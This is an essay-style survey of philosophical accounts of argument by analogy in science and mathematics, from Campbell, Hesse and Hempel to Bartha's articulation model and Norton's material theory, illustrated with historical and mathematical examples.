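The measured viscosity of nitrogen at room temperature gives a d of about 0.3 billionths of a meter. The density of the gas does not appear in the formula, so a thin gas should be just as viscous as a dense one over a wide range of densities. This surprised Maxwell, who derived it and then confirmed it by experiment in the 1860s.

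Campbell counted a change of this kind as a success for the original theory, because the analogy had pointed to it all along. This gives the original theory too much credit, since the theory of sizeless points had failed. The evidence for the new version is Maxwell's result about density, which is the kind of further consequence Hempel asked for. The billiard-ball analogy gave physicists a reason to choose one change among the endless ways of altering a formula, but it was a poor guide in places. Warming air by one degree at constant volume takes about two-thirds more heat than warming a gas of smooth hard balls would, because most air molecules have two atoms and take up energy by spinning.

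### Meaning before testing

Hesse revived Campbell's argument in the 1950s. She held that a model suggests ways of extending a theory that nobody would see by studying the calculus alone. These suggestions come from features of the source that no one has yet found or ruled out in the target, as size was for molecules before anyone considered viscosity. Her later account of which of these features may be carried over relies on causal connections. In a related argument, Achinstein's *Models, Analogies, and Theories* (1964), the article with the swans and line segments, held that a shared calculus is usually not enough for what scientists use analogies to do, and that Braithwaite and others had overlooked physical similarities.

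The philosopher Kenneth Schaffner later used a different argument against the idea that analogies are "heuristic at best". If "molecule" means only "whatever makes these formulas true", an experimenter has no idea what to look for. Someone has to say that molecules are small bodies with a mass, a speed and perhaps a diameter before anyone can think of an experiment that bears on them. Since models and analogies often supply this meaning, Schaffner argued, they are involved in justification as well as discovery.

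He was right that a hypothesis needs a meaning before anyone can test it, but an analogy can give it a meaning without giving any reason to believe it. Michelson and Morley could look for the Earth's motion through the ether because physicists had compared the ether to ordinary media, which things can move through, but the result of their test went against the analogy.

It is uncertain how far the empiricists disagreed with this. Lutz thinks that many criticisms of the Received View misrepresent it. Hempel came to accept that a new theory's vocabulary draws part of its meaning from words scientists already understand, though he denied that this amounted to an analogical model. The philosopher Frederick Suppe thought that the final version of the Received View, if taken as a description of real things, was very close to Campbell's position. But he still thought a theory could do without a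 picture like the billiard balls.

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel is even harder to place. Suppe lists him with Campbell and Hesse, because he wanted theories to include a concrete model as well as a formal one. Gamboa lists him with Keynes and Hempel, as someone who thought that analogies are not evidence. Both could be correct, since someone can think that a model is part of a theory's meaning and still look elsewhere for reasons to believe the theory.

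### Reasons to test a hypothesis

In 1988 the philosopher Joseph Agassi put the sceptical view as a dilemma. Gamboa explains it with a coach who hears that a great basketball player would probably be good at volleyball. If the coach can't say what the two sports have in common, the likeness is too vague to support any conclusion. If the coach can list the shared skills (jumping, quickness, coordination), he or she can argue that most people with those skills are good at volleyball. That argument is an ordinary generalization and no longer relies on the comparison between the sports.

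Gamboa replies with the example of studies that use rats to find out whether chemicals harm men's fertility. Sperm develop in much the same way in both species, but there are important differences. For example, testosterone alone keeps sperm production going in rats, while men appear to need a second hormone. Men also produce far less sperm for the size of their testes. Gamboa argues that a generalization over the shared features would leave out these differences, which the researchers have to weigh. A follower of Agassi could add the differences to the generalization as exceptions. But that requires knowing which differences matter for a particular chemical, and researchers often use rats before they know this.

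Agassi's dilemma and Hempel's argument are both directed at the claim that an analogy supports its conclusion or explains something. They are much weaker objections to the claim that an analogy gives a hypothesis initial plausibility. Braithwaite's dead ends are also a weaker objection to that claim, because a hypothesis can deserve a test and then fail it. Carnap's remarks about visualizing hardly apply to an argument like Priestley's, which compared a theorem with an experiment and needed no picture. These objections also do not refute Campbell's more modest point that endless theories would fit any given set of laws and a scientist can't test them all.

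Azzouni (2022) gives the best current defense of the sceptical view in *Syntactically Recharacterizing Analogies, Assessing Theories of Assessing Analogies*, placing analogies entirely in the context of discovery. For Azzouni, analogies are valuable because they let scientists take sentences and equations that have worked in one field and try them in another. Any justification comes from background knowledge about the particular case and from later testing. Azzouni distrusts talk of initial plausibility, at least as Bartha uses it, because saying there is "some reason to believe" a hypothesis is very close to saying there is some reason to think it true, which brings back the stronger claim. Azzouni also admits finding it very hard to judge which past analogies were plausible, because knowing how they turned out affects the judgment.

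The worry about hindsight is serious, since Priestley's argument is famous partly because he was right. But the sceptics' claim that analogies have heuristic value may itself imply that they lend plausibility. Azzouni's account suggests that scientists might try a borrowed equation because mathematicians already know how to solve it, which has no bearing on whether it is true. If that is all that "heuristic value" means, the sceptics are consistent. But Carnap and Hempel seem to have meant that good analogies tend to lead scientists to hypotheses that work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 in 100 hypotheses suggested by good analogies survive testing, against 2 in 100 of the others that scientists might have tried. Then knowing that a hypothesis came from a good analogy is a reason, before any test, to think it more likely to survive. Nobody has collected such figures, so the size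 of the effect is unknown, and it may be small in fields where people draw analogies carelessly. But someone who thinks there is no effect at all should not recommend analogies as a guide to discovery, except perhaps to save work.

The sceptical view is easiest to accept where tests are quick and easy. Schaumann could soon find out whether the new compound killed pain by testing it on mice and rats. On this view, comparing the old Andean pots with the work of today's potters gives archaeologists an idea but no support for it. They would then have to find something to check. If the ancient potters marked their pots to tell them apart in a shared kiln, for example, pots from the same firing should carry several different marks.

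## The view that a good analogy carries over a known connection

Hesse looked for an analogy's support in a connection within the source, whereas Mill looked for it in the number of likenesses between source and target, and the empiricists looked for it in later tests. On this view, a likeness matters only if the connection depends on it. In the case of the Andean pots, the source connects the marks with the shared kilns, and an archaeologist can ask whether the same connection could have held in the ancient Andes.

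### Hesse's three conditions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out three conditions that Hesse placed on an acceptable argument from analogy in science:

1. The source and target share some observable features, which makes the analogy material in her sense.
2. In the source, a causal relation links the shared features to the projected feature, and nobody has a compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation holds in the target.
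3. Nobody has shown that the target lacks an essential property or causal relation of the source.

An argument that breaks any of these conditions gives its conclusion no support, however many similarities it lists. This improves on Mill's account, but each condition also rules out some arguments that look good.

The first condition seems wrong for mathematics, where Bartha thinks that material analogy plays no role. Cangiotti and Nappo (2022), in *Reasoning by Analogy in Mathematical Practice*, disagree. They think that a mathematical analogy supports a conjecture only if it relies on likenesses that mathematicians can recognize before they have a theory. One of their examples concerns the numbers of corners (V), edges (E) and faces (F) of a solid with flat faces and no dents. A polygon has as many corners as edges, while for such a solid V − E + F = 2. The mathematician George Pólya noticed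 that the two formulas look alike if we count a polygon as one face and a solid as one solid (S):

V − E + F = 1 (polygons)

V − E + F − S = 1 (solids)

A cube, for instance, gives 8 − 12 + 6 − 1 = 1. Cangiotti and Nappo regard this match as little more than a hint, since it could be a coincidence. They put more trust in an argument adapted from Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Removing one face of the cube and flattening the rest leaves 8 corners, 12 edges and 5 faces, and 8 − 12 + 5 = 1. Drawing diagonals to cut the faces into triangles keeps the total at 1, because each diagonal adds one edge and one face. The outer triangles are then removed one at a time. Each removal takes away either an edge and a face, or a corner, two edges and a face, so the total is still 1 when a single triangle remains. This procedure doesn't seem to depend on the solid being a cube, so it gives a good reason to expect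 the same result for other solids.

The second argument is clearly better, because the procedure shows why the formula holds for the cube, which is a connection inside the source. So the example supports Hesse's general approach more than her demand that the likeness be observable.

Physicists have also done well with purely formal analogies. Erwin Schrödinger used one to guess the form of a relativistic wave equation, and the philosopher Mark Steiner thought the success of such guesses should puzzle us. Bartha replies that each of Steiner's cases can be divided into steps, at least one of which has a physical basis. The philosopher Doreen Fraser has since described a harder case, in which physicists carried methods between statistical mechanics and quantum field theory despite large physical differences.

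### Franklin without a cause

Franklin's argument that pointed metal would attract lightning seems to break the second condition, because he knew of no causal link between attraction to pointed metal and the twelve similarities on his list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a strong correlation in the source can be enough.

In Hesse's defense, Franklin did have causal ideas about storms. In *Observations and Suppositions Towards Forming a New Hypothesis*, also from 1749, he tried to explain thunder gusts by an "electrical fire" that is strongly attracted to water and passes with a snap from bodies that have more of it to bodies that have less. If lightning and laboratory sparks are the same stuff, points should affect both in the same way, even if nobody knows how. A common cause would then connect the twelve known properties to the thirteenth. This reply keeps the second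 condition by loosening it a good deal, because the arguer no longer has to know the causal relation and only needs some reason to think there is one.

### Heat as a fluid

In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, many scientists thought heat was a fluid that could not be created or destroyed. They thought it flowed from hot places to cold ones much as a liquid runs downhill, and this comparison helped physicists develop the theory of heat conduction. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot compared a steam engine to a water wheel. Water turns the wheel by falling, and none of it is used up. Carnot supposed that heat likewise drives an engine by falling from a hot body to a cold one, without any of it being used up.

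In the 1840s James Joule made falling weights turn a paddle in a tank of water, and the water got warmer. The paddle was producing heat, which it could not do if heat were a fluid of fixed quantity. An engine does the reverse, giving out less heat than it takes in because some of the heat becomes work. Conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow, so by Hesse's third condition the analogy between heat and a fluid was no longer acceptable.

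Her verdict is right about what heat is, but it is too sweeping. When heat passes through a wall, none of it turns into work, so once the temperatures have settled, as much comes out of one side as goes in at the other. Doubling the thickness of the wall halves the flow, just as doubling the length of a pipe does. The comparison with a fluid therefore still predicts how heat moves through a wall. Carnot's main conclusion also survived, although later physicists had to find a new argument for it. The most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat does depend only on the two temperatures.

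Whether a difference is essential depends on what someone is trying to infer. Bartha makes this objection to Hesse, who applied her third condition to the analogy as a whole before considering what inference it would be used to support.

### Structure-mapping and life on Mars

The psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed in 1983 that structure is what matters in an analogy. Her structure-mapping theory distinguishes properties of single objects, such as being yellow, from relations between objects, such as one attracting another or being heavier than it. The theory also includes higher-order relations, which hold between other relations, as when one object attracts another and this causes the second to revolve around the first.

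The standard example compares the solar system with an early picture of the atom. People don't expect the nucleus to be yellow like the sun. They also ignore the fact that the sun is hotter than the planets, because it doesn't help explain why the planets orbit. Attraction, difference in mass and revolution form a connected system, and people carry the whole system over to the nucleus and its electrons. Under Gentner's Systematicity Principle, a feature that belongs to such a system is more likely to transfer than an isolated one. She and her colleagues built the theory into a computer program that takes descriptions of a source and a target, finds the best match between them and scores it.

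This account of how people find and use analogies has been very influential, but it works less well as a standard for judging arguments. A perfect structural match can be worthless, as Achinstein's example of swans and line segments shows, and a closer match can even weaken an argument.

The planetary scientist Christopher McKay noted in 1993 that microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, like Antarctica, but about 3.5 billion years ago it was probably warmer. Present-day Mars is therefore more similar to Antarctica, and the feature they share, cold, is causally connected with life, so the Systematicity Principle favors the argument for life on Mars now. But cold makes life harder. If microbes can survive in Antarctica despite the cold, they would have had a better chance on a warmer Mars, so the argument for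 life on ancient Mars is better.

A programmer could fix this case by having the program count shared obstacles against the conclusion. But someone would first have to know that cold is an obstacle to life, and the structure of the match does not supply that knowledge.

### Bartha's articulation model

Bartha's model, from *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), keeps Hesse's interest in vertical relations but doesn't require them to be causal, and doesn't require the likenesses to be observable. Someone who wants to assess an argument takes three steps:

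1. State the connection in the source between the known similarities and the projected feature. Bartha calls this the prior association.
2. Find the features of the source on which that connection depends. These are the critical features.
3. Check the target. It must have a counterpart of at least one critical feature, and there must be no critical feature that it is known to lack.

If the target is known to lack a critical feature, that is a critical difference, and a single one defeats the argument. A critical feature that nobody has yet checked for in the target does not count against the argument. An argument that passes gives its conclusion initial plausibility, but the model does not assign the conclusion a probability.

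The connection can be of several kinds, and most of the examples so far fit one of them:

| Connection in the source | What the arguer infers about the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | A similar result from similar causes or assumptions | Beta-blockers slow the heart in animals by blocking the receptors for adrenaline. Adrenaline works the same way in people, so beta-blockers should slow the human heart too. |
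| Explanatory | A similar explanation for a similar result | Priestley's inverse-square law |
| Functional | A similar purpose for a similar object | The marks on old Andean pots |
| Correlative | A further feature that has gone along with the others | Franklin's lightning |

Kenny Easwaran, who gives the example of beta-blockers in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, considers this classification one of the book's main achievements.

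### Rectangles and boxes

The square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. For example, with a perimeter of 20, a 4 by 6 rectangle has an area of 24 and a 5 by 5 square has an area of 25. Someone who knows this might guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. With a surface area of 54, a 2 by 3 by 4.2 box has a volume of 25.2 and a cube of side 3 has a volume of 27.

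In Bartha's model, the connection in the source is a proof. If a rectangle's perimeter is 20 and one side is x, the other side is 10 − x and the area is x(10 − x). A curve is level at its highest point, so the slope, 10 − 2x, is zero there, and both sides are 5. This proof depends on the formulas for area and perimeter, on the perimeter being fixed, and on the rule for finding a maximum. Boxes have corresponding formulas for volume and surface area, and the surface area is fixed. The rule for finding a maximum must also carry over, and it has a version for two variables, so the argument passes Bartha's test.

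Another proof, without calculus, makes it easier to see what has to carry over. The square root of the product of two positive numbers is never greater than their average, and equals it only when the numbers are the same. The sides of the rectangle have an average of 5, so the area is at most 5², or 25. A similar inequality holds for any quantity of numbers, as Bar-Natan notes in *Odds, Ends, Unfinished*. For a box with sides x, y and z, we can apply it to the areas of three faces, xy, yz and zx. These add up to half the surface, which is 27, so their average is 9. Their product is the square of the volume. With three numbers we take the cube root instead of the square root:

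∛(xy × yz × zx) ≤ 9, so (xyz)² ≤ 729 and xyz ≤ 27

The volume reaches 27 only when the three faces are equal, which makes the box a cube, so the guess is correct. For the analogy to hold, the inequality had to carry over from two numbers to three. A mathematician could have judged the analogy promising before finding this proof, as long as there was no known reason why the inequality should fail for three numbers.

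A third proof is even shorter, but it fails the test. Call the sides of the rectangle 5 + t and 5 − t. The area is then 25 − t², which is largest when t is 0. This works because whatever one side gains, the other loses. The same is not true of boxes with equal surfaces. The sides of the cube add up to 9 and those of the other box add up to 9.2, although both have a surface of 54. Because of this critical difference, an argument from this proof does not support the conclusion about boxes, even though that conclusion is true. Bartha accepts this in *Analogical Arguments in Mathematics* (2013). He thinks that different proofs make different arguments from analogy, and that it is up to the person proposing the analogy to find a proof that can be imitated.

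An argument can also pass the test and have a false conclusion. Bartha gives an example from group theory. A group is a collection of things that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of an object. In some groups the order of combination never matters, so ab = ba for all members a and b. Suppose that in some group abab = aabb for every a and b. Canceling an a on the left and a b on the right gives ba = ab, so order never matters in that group. By analogy, order should also never matter in a group where ababab = aaabbb for every a and b. The first proof relies on cancellation, which works in every group, so the argument passes. But there is a group of 27 members in which the second equation always holds and order sometimes matters.

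Bartha accepts this as a good argument that failed, since a test of plausibility should not be a test of truth. But anyone who tries the same cancellation on the longer equation gets baba = aabb and can cancel nothing more. This one line of algebra shows that the old proof is not enough, and it is hard to say whether it belongs to checking the analogy or to attempting the new proof.

### Meperidine and Mars

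Outside mathematics there is usually no proof to consult. When Schaumann saw meperidine make mice curve their tails, the source of the analogy was morphine, and the connection was that morphine both curved the tail and relieved pain. Nobody knew why the two effects went together. The test is easy to pass in such a case. Meperidine shared the effect on the tail, and nobody could point to a critical difference because nobody knew what else pain relief depended on.

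Pharmacologists now know that both effects come from the drug's action on opioid receptors, which they identified in the 1970s. This lets them recognize a critical difference between morphine and loperamide, a common remedy for diarrhea. Loperamide acts on the same receptors but barely enters the brain at normal doses, so it doesn't relieve pain as morphine does. A chemist in 1934 could not have predicted this by applying Bartha's three steps more carefully, because it required later knowledge of how the drugs work.

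The argument for life on Mars has changed in the same way. According to Easwaran, the lack of liquid water and a suitable atmosphere greatly weakened the comparison with the Earth, until researchers learned that Mars had both billions of years ago. The discovery of life in Antarctic ice and rock then made the cold look less important. Even the moons in Reid's list may be relevant, but as evidence against his conclusion, since some scientists think that life on Earth began in tide pools and the moons of Mars are too small to raise tides.

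### Bartha's argument from symmetry

Bartha also tries to explain why people should take the conclusion of an argument that passes his test seriously. He begins with a used-car buyer, who would be irrational to value one car at $10,000 and another at $12,000 if the two were alike in everything the buyer cares about. Suppose the buyer knows that the cars are alike in everything except possibly color, but doesn't yet know the color of either. The first turns out to be blue, and the buyer values it at $12,000. The second might also be blue, so it might also be worth $12,000 to the buyer.

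Next, suppose the buyer is only deciding which cars deserve a closer look. One car is already on the list. A second car matches it in some relevant respects, and the buyer knows of no relevant differences. The second car might be just as good, so it should go on the list too. Bartha then applies the same reasoning to hypotheses. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen wrote that "problems which are essentially the same must receive essentially the same solution". Bartha's version is that problems which might be essentially the same might have essentially the same solution, and he thinks this is enough to make the solution worth investigating.

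Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, gives a related argument about a mathematician who has not yet proved the result about rectangles and knows only as much about them as we know about boxes. The mathematician might later accept the result, so should not dismiss it now. We are in the same position with boxes, so we should not dismiss the guess about the cube.

This argument is weaker than the one about cars. A lottery ticket might win, but ignoring it is not a mistake. Similarly, a mathematician might come to accept many different guesses but has time to look into only a few.

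### Does the test admit too much?

A single shared critical feature is enough to pass Bartha's test if nobody knows of a critical difference. Easwaran worried about this for much of the book, though the argument about the cars removed most of the worry. But if a buyer cares about color and has a red Toyota on the list, then by Bartha's reasoning any car the buyer knows only to be red should go on the list too. Easwaran answers that a buyer with little time can start with the cars that have more known points in their favor. That is sensible, but it brings back the comparison of degrees that the test was meant to avoid.

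The test is also easier to pass when people know less. Caffeine keeps people awake by acting on the nervous system. Suppose a diver finds an unfamiliar sea creature, and all anyone knows about it is that it has a nervous system. The hypothesis that caffeine would keep it awake passes, mostly because nobody has had a chance to find a critical difference. Mill would have reasonably objected that people know too little about the creature to draw any conclusion.

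Bartha himself gives examples of bad arguments that pass the simple version of the test. One, in simplified form, rewrites the area of a rectangle, xy, as xy + (n − 2)x³, where n is the number of dimensions. The two formulas are equal for a rectangle because n − 2 is zero. But setting n to 3 and including the third side, z, gives a box a "volume" of xyz + x³. A cube with a surface area of 54 then has a "volume" of 54, while a 13 by 1 by 1 box with the same surface area has a "volume" of 2,210. Bartha excludes such tricks by requiring that any unusual way of writing a formula have a reason in the original proof.

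Another example concerns a solid ball, which stays in one piece when its center point is removed. An analogy with a line segment, which splits in two when its midpoint is removed, wrongly predicts that the ball will split too. Bartha's remedy here is to look first at the case nearest the segment, a flat disk, which also stays in one piece. Both remedies work, but he had to add them after seeing the bad arguments, and he admits that the rule about formulas is imprecise.

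Walliser, Zwirn and Zwirn object in *Analogical Reasoning as an Inference Scheme* (2021) that terms such as "essential", "relevant" and "critical" remain ambiguous in Bartha's model, and Norton complains in *The Material Theory of Induction* that criteria of this kind always leave something to intuition. Bartha replies that he never meant to provide a complete logic of analogy, and that a guideline can be useful without being one. His reply is fair, but the guideline is much more useful in some fields than in others. A written proof shows what it depends on, so a critic of the argument about boxes knows where to look for a difference, whereas a critic of Schaumann in 1934 would have had very little to guide that search.

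## The view that background facts do all the work

A critic of Schaumann in 1934 would have needed to know what pain relief depends on. But anyone who knew that could have checked meperidine for it directly, without comparing it to morphine. Some philosophers have concluded that an analogy is only as good as the general knowledge behind it. In one version, the arguer adds that knowledge as a premise, which makes the argument deductive. Norton goes further. He thinks each good analogy rests on its own particular fact about the world, and that no general pattern separates good analogies from bad ones.

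### Aristotle's argument from example

Aristotle, in *Prior Analytics*, considers whether it would be bad for Athens to fight its neighbor Thebes. Thebes had fought its own neighbor, Phocis, and the war had gone badly for the Thebans. The argument runs like this:

1. For Thebes, fighting its neighbor Phocis was an evil.
2. So fighting neighbors is an evil.
3. For Athens, fighting Thebes would be fighting a neighbor.
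4. So for Athens, fighting Thebes would be an evil.

Line 4 follows deductively from lines 2 and 3, so only the step from line 1 to line 2 is risky. One war is poor evidence about wars between neighbors in general, though Aristotle mentions "similar cases" in the plural, which helps a little. Someone who already had good evidence for line 2 would not need to mention Phocis.

Aristotle also described an argument from likeness, which goes from one case to another without stating a generalization. He recommended it to debaters because an opponent who would resist a general claim may accept a likeness. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he typically supplied a general principle when he defended his own analogies. For example, he compared the saltiness of the sea to that of sweat, on the principle that natural processes such as heating leave an earthy residue. The analogy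 still failed, because most of the sea's salt comes from rocks that rain and rivers wear away.

### Two Mustangs

In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* (1987), the artificial intelligence researchers Davies and Russell looked for a better premise than line 2. They wanted a computer to draw conclusions by analogy only when it should, so the premise had to guarantee the conclusion. But the source also had to be necessary, so the premise could guarantee the conclusion only when combined with information about the source.

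Davies (1988), in *Determination, Uniformity, and Relevance*, explains the idea with two car owners. Bob and Sue own 1982 Mustangs of the same model, with the same engine and in good condition. A dealer offers Sue $3,500 for hers, and Bob concludes he could get about the same for his. Sue's car may also be red, but that is no reason to think Bob's is. The cars are equally similar in both inferences, so no measure of their overall similarity can explain why one inference is good and the other is bad.

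Bob is relying on a determination rule, which is background knowledge that certain features fix another feature, even if he doesn't know how they do it. He knows that a car's make, model, design, engine, condition and year fix its value. Write F(x) for all of these features of a car x, and G(x) for its value. The rule is then:

For all x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y).

The two cars match in all these features and Sue's is worth $3,500, so Bob's must be too. The rule doesn't include any amount, so Bob could not have worked out the figure from the rule and his own car, and had to learn it from Sue's. No such rule holds for color, because Ford painted otherwise identical Mustangs in different colors.

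Some determination rules concern a yes-or-no question. For instance, someone might know that either every car leaving San Francisco by the Golden Gate Bridge pays a toll or none does. They can then find out which by watching a single car.

A careful buyer would add mileage and accident history to Bob's list, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does. Adding a factor that turns out not to matter does no logical harm, but it makes matching cars harder to find. If the list were long enough, only an exact copy of Bob's car would match.

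The main objection to determination rules is that they are at least as hard to establish as the conclusions they support. Medical researchers test drugs on animals without a complete list of the features that determine a drug's effects, partly to catch reactions that nobody predicted. If they had to establish the rule first, they could rarely run these tests.

This objection is too strong for used cars. Bob might have noticed that matching Hondas sell for matching prices, and so do matching Chevrolets, without hearing the price of a Mustang. Those pairs, which include neither his car nor Sue's, would give him good evidence for the rule. People often know what something depends on long before they can predict it. For example, Davies and Russell point out that nationality determines native language, with a few exceptions, although no theory could derive a language's grammar from facts about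 the nation that speaks it.

The objection is much stronger for drugs. A pharmacologist can look up how often earlier drugs had the same effect in rats as in people, but some drugs had different effects, so this gives a success rate rather than a rule. The objection is stronger still for the first thing of its kind, because there are no earlier cases to check.

### Norton's material theory

Norton's theory covers all reasoning that goes beyond its evidence, including analogy. Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, illustrates it with the chemist Marie Curie, who had a tiny sample of radium chloride. She saw that its crystals were like those of barium chloride and concluded that all radium chloride forms such crystals. The sample was also in Paris, but she would have been foolish to conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris. The two inferences have the same form. What makes the one about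 crystals good is a fact of chemistry, that a substance of definite composition generally has a characteristic crystal form. (Some substances have more than one, as carbon does in diamond and graphite, so Curie was taking a small risk.)

Norton calls the fact that supports an analogical inference the "fact of analogy". It is true of both source and target, and it either entails the conclusion or makes it likely. Bartha points out that in Norton's own examples this fact is usually a generalization, like Aristotle's, or a determination rule, but Norton does not insist on any particular form. Norton thinks that to learn how strong an analogy is, we should investigate this fact rather than keep looking for better rules about similarity.

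### Mountains on the moon

In *The Starry Messenger* (1610), Galileo reported that, through a telescope, the line between the moon's bright and dark parts was uneven, and bright points appeared in the dark part, some way beyond the line. These points grew and eventually joined the bright part. On Earth the rising sun lights the tops of mountains while the plains below are still dark, so Galileo concluded that the bright points were mountaintops.

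He also worked out how high they were. Some of the points were more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter beyond the edge of the sunlight. If the moon's radius is 1,000 miles, that is 100 miles. A ray of sunlight that just grazes the surface at the edge continues in a straight line and strikes the peak 100 miles farther on. Where it grazes the surface, the ray is at right angles to the moon's radius. The moon's center, the grazing point and the peak therefore form a right-angled triangle. Its shorter sides are 1,000 and 100 miles, and its longest side is the radius plus the height of the mountain, h:

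(1,000 + h)² = 1,000² + 100² = 1,010,000

The square root of 1,010,000 is about 1,005, so the mountain is about 5 miles high. Galileo rounded down and gave the height as more than four miles. The answer depends heavily on the distance, since a peak 50 miles beyond the edge would be about a mile and a quarter high.

*The Material Theory of Induction* argues that the similarity between the Earth and the moon contributes very little to Galileo's argument that the moon has mountains. The argument looks like an analogy because mountains on Earth catch the light before the plains do, and something similar happens on the moon. But according to the book, his conclusions rest on the fact that the moving dark patches on the moon are shadows, which straight rays of sunlight produce there just as they do here, and the rest follows by geometry. The Earth was only a convenient illustration. Galileo could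 have used a person's head turning toward a lantern in a dark room, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

Galileo still had to accept that the patches were shadows. This was fairly safe, since they changed as shadows do, but he had not ruled out every other explanation. In the same book he suggested that a substance denser than the surrounding ether might cover the moon and affect how we see its edge. Sunlight skims the surface on its way to the peaks, so it would pass through a lot of this substance. If the substance bent light strongly enough, the bright points might have been something like mirages.

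### The nucleus as a drop of liquid

In the 1930s physicists compared the atomic nucleus with a drop of liquid. Molecules at the surface of a drop are pulled inward, so enlarging the surface takes energy. Suppose the same is true of a nucleus with A particles, Z of which are protons. Its volume is proportional to A, so its radius is proportional to A^(1/3) and its surface energy to A^(2/3). The protons repel one another, with an energy proportional to Z²/A^(1/3). Dividing this energy by the surface energy gives a ratio proportional to Z²/A. When this ratio is too large, the slightest disturbance will split the nucleus.

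The calculated limit is about 42. For the most common form of uranium, the ratio is 92²/238, or about 36, which is close enough to the limit that uranium should split fairly easily. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch used the drop analogy to explain the splitting of uranium in 1939, and Niels Bohr and John Wheeler worked out the details.

John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf later discussed the comparison between a nucleus and a liquid drop in a textbook on nuclear physics. They listed similarities and differences, including that quantum mechanics governs the particles in a nucleus while the molecules in a drop behave classically. They thought the analogy was probably "only very superficial". They tested it by working out what the drop model implied and comparing that with measurements, rather than by weighing one list against the other. The model spaced the energy levels of nuclei much too far apart,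 but it got the limit for splitting about right. A single score for how much a nucleus resembles a drop would have hidden the difference between these two results.

Engineers treat analogies in the same way. When hot gas flows through a tube, it loses heat to the walls and loses momentum through friction with them. The Reynolds analogy treats these two processes as the same, equating a standard measure of heat transfer with one-eighth of a standard measure of friction. This lets engineers estimate heat transfer, which is hard to measure, from the drop in pressure caused by friction, which is easy to measure. Experiments have shown that the equation is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow. It fails for liquids and for any smooth flow, and nobody found these limits by comparing the general properties of heat and momentum.

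### Warnings and extra conditions

Norton's list of failed analogies includes seas on the moon, canals on Mars, heat as a fluid, the ether and whales. Whales look and live so much like fish that someone who had only seen them from a distance might expect them to have gills and lay eggs.

Norton took the bare form of the argument from a logic textbook, which also requires that the shared feature be causally connected to the projected one. Norton replies that this requirement would not have exposed the failures, because living underwater is causally connected to having gills, and waves in air and water do depend on a medium.

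Textbooks also warn against "false analogy" and give entertaining examples. According to Norton, readers recognize these as false only because they already know the facts. Only a reader who knows that whales come up to breathe can tell that the warning applies to whales, and that reader doesn't need it. The logician Stanley Jevons reviewed many good and bad analogies in 1879 and concluded that there was no way to be sure of arguing safely by analogy. He advised people to look for the general laws that govern the case.

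Hesse and Bartha tried to do better by adding conditions, and Norton argues that this process never ends. Hesse required a causal relation, but she herself listed several competing accounts of causation, so her readers still need to know what counts as causal. Bartha's articulation model allows four kinds of connection, each with its own conditions. For one kind of predictive analogy, he lists five things that affect plausibility, and the user still has to balance them by judgment. The connections in the source also involve other kinds of inference, such as explanation and statistical prediction, so a complete formal theory of analogy would have to include a formal theory of each.

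Norton calls this cycle of counterexamples and repairs a "death spiral", and he finds it in other parts of inductive logic too. In his view, the repairs help for a while because each adds facts about the cases at hand. He concludes that we should rely on the facts from the start.

The philosopher Alan Baker has suggested that we could instead accept a simple pattern as a default and abandon it when we have reason to. One such pattern is "all observed Fs have been G, so the next F will be G". Norton answers that a default should be right most of the time, and that this one would nearly always be wrong if F and G could be any properties. It looks reliable in textbooks because examples like "all observed emeralds have been green" already use well-chosen properties.

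That is a good reply to Baker. The argument that there will always be more conditions to add is less conclusive, because it relies partly on the failure of attempts so far. It also counts only against a complete set of rules, which Bartha never meant to provide. Norton accepts that accounts like Bartha's could be quite useful in practice.

### When nobody knows the common fact

Bartha thinks Norton is right about Galileo, who knew how light behaves and so had independent support for the common fact. But Bartha objects that people most often want an analogy when they don't yet know what the two cases have in common.

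One of Bartha's examples comes from geometry. A median of a triangle is a line from a corner to the middle of the opposite side, and the three medians always meet at a point. This suggests that in a tetrahedron, a solid with four triangular faces, the lines from each corner to the center of the opposite face also meet at a point. They do, and a common fact explains both results. If equal weights are placed at the corners of a tetrahedron, the three weights on any one face balance at the center of that face, so all four together must balance somewhere on the line from there to the fourth corner. This is true of every face, so all four lines pass through the balance point. The same reasoning works for a triangle with three weights. But someone who already had this argument could prove the result about tetrahedra without the analogy. In such cases, Bartha says, finding the common fact is the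 goal of the reasoning, so that fact cannot also be its starting point.

In other cases nobody can say what the common fact is. Archaeologists know that San people in southern Africa have used certain images as symbols of religious ideas and hallucinations. From this they infer that very similar images had a similar purpose in the rock art of the San's ancestors 3,000 years ago and in European cave art more than 20,000 years old. The claim that humans use certain images to symbolize religious ideas is too broad to support a conclusion about any particular cave. Bartha doubts that anyone can state a narrower version that is both plausible and strong enough to support one.

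Norton replies that he is explaining what makes an analogy good, not how scientists find good ones. The fact has to be true, but the scientist doesn't have to know it. Many physicists rely on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory, without realizing it, and their reasoning is no worse for that. If there is no such fact, Norton calls the inference an "inductive fallacy". He says this of Stoney's 1871 comparison of the light of hydrogen with musical harmonics. Atoms do not produce light in that way, so the analogy never had any support.

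Norton's position is consistent, but it implies that two scientists could reason equally carefully from equally good evidence, and one would be committing a fallacy only because the facts turned out differently. Most people would prefer to say that the unlucky scientist made a reasonable guess. Bartha's test allows this, because it depends on what people know at the time.

Norton still gives useful advice to someone in Stoney's position, who should work out what would have to be true of both cases and then check it. Stoney needed all the lines of hydrogen to be harmonics of a single vibration, and the one main visible line that did not fit was already a reason for doubt.

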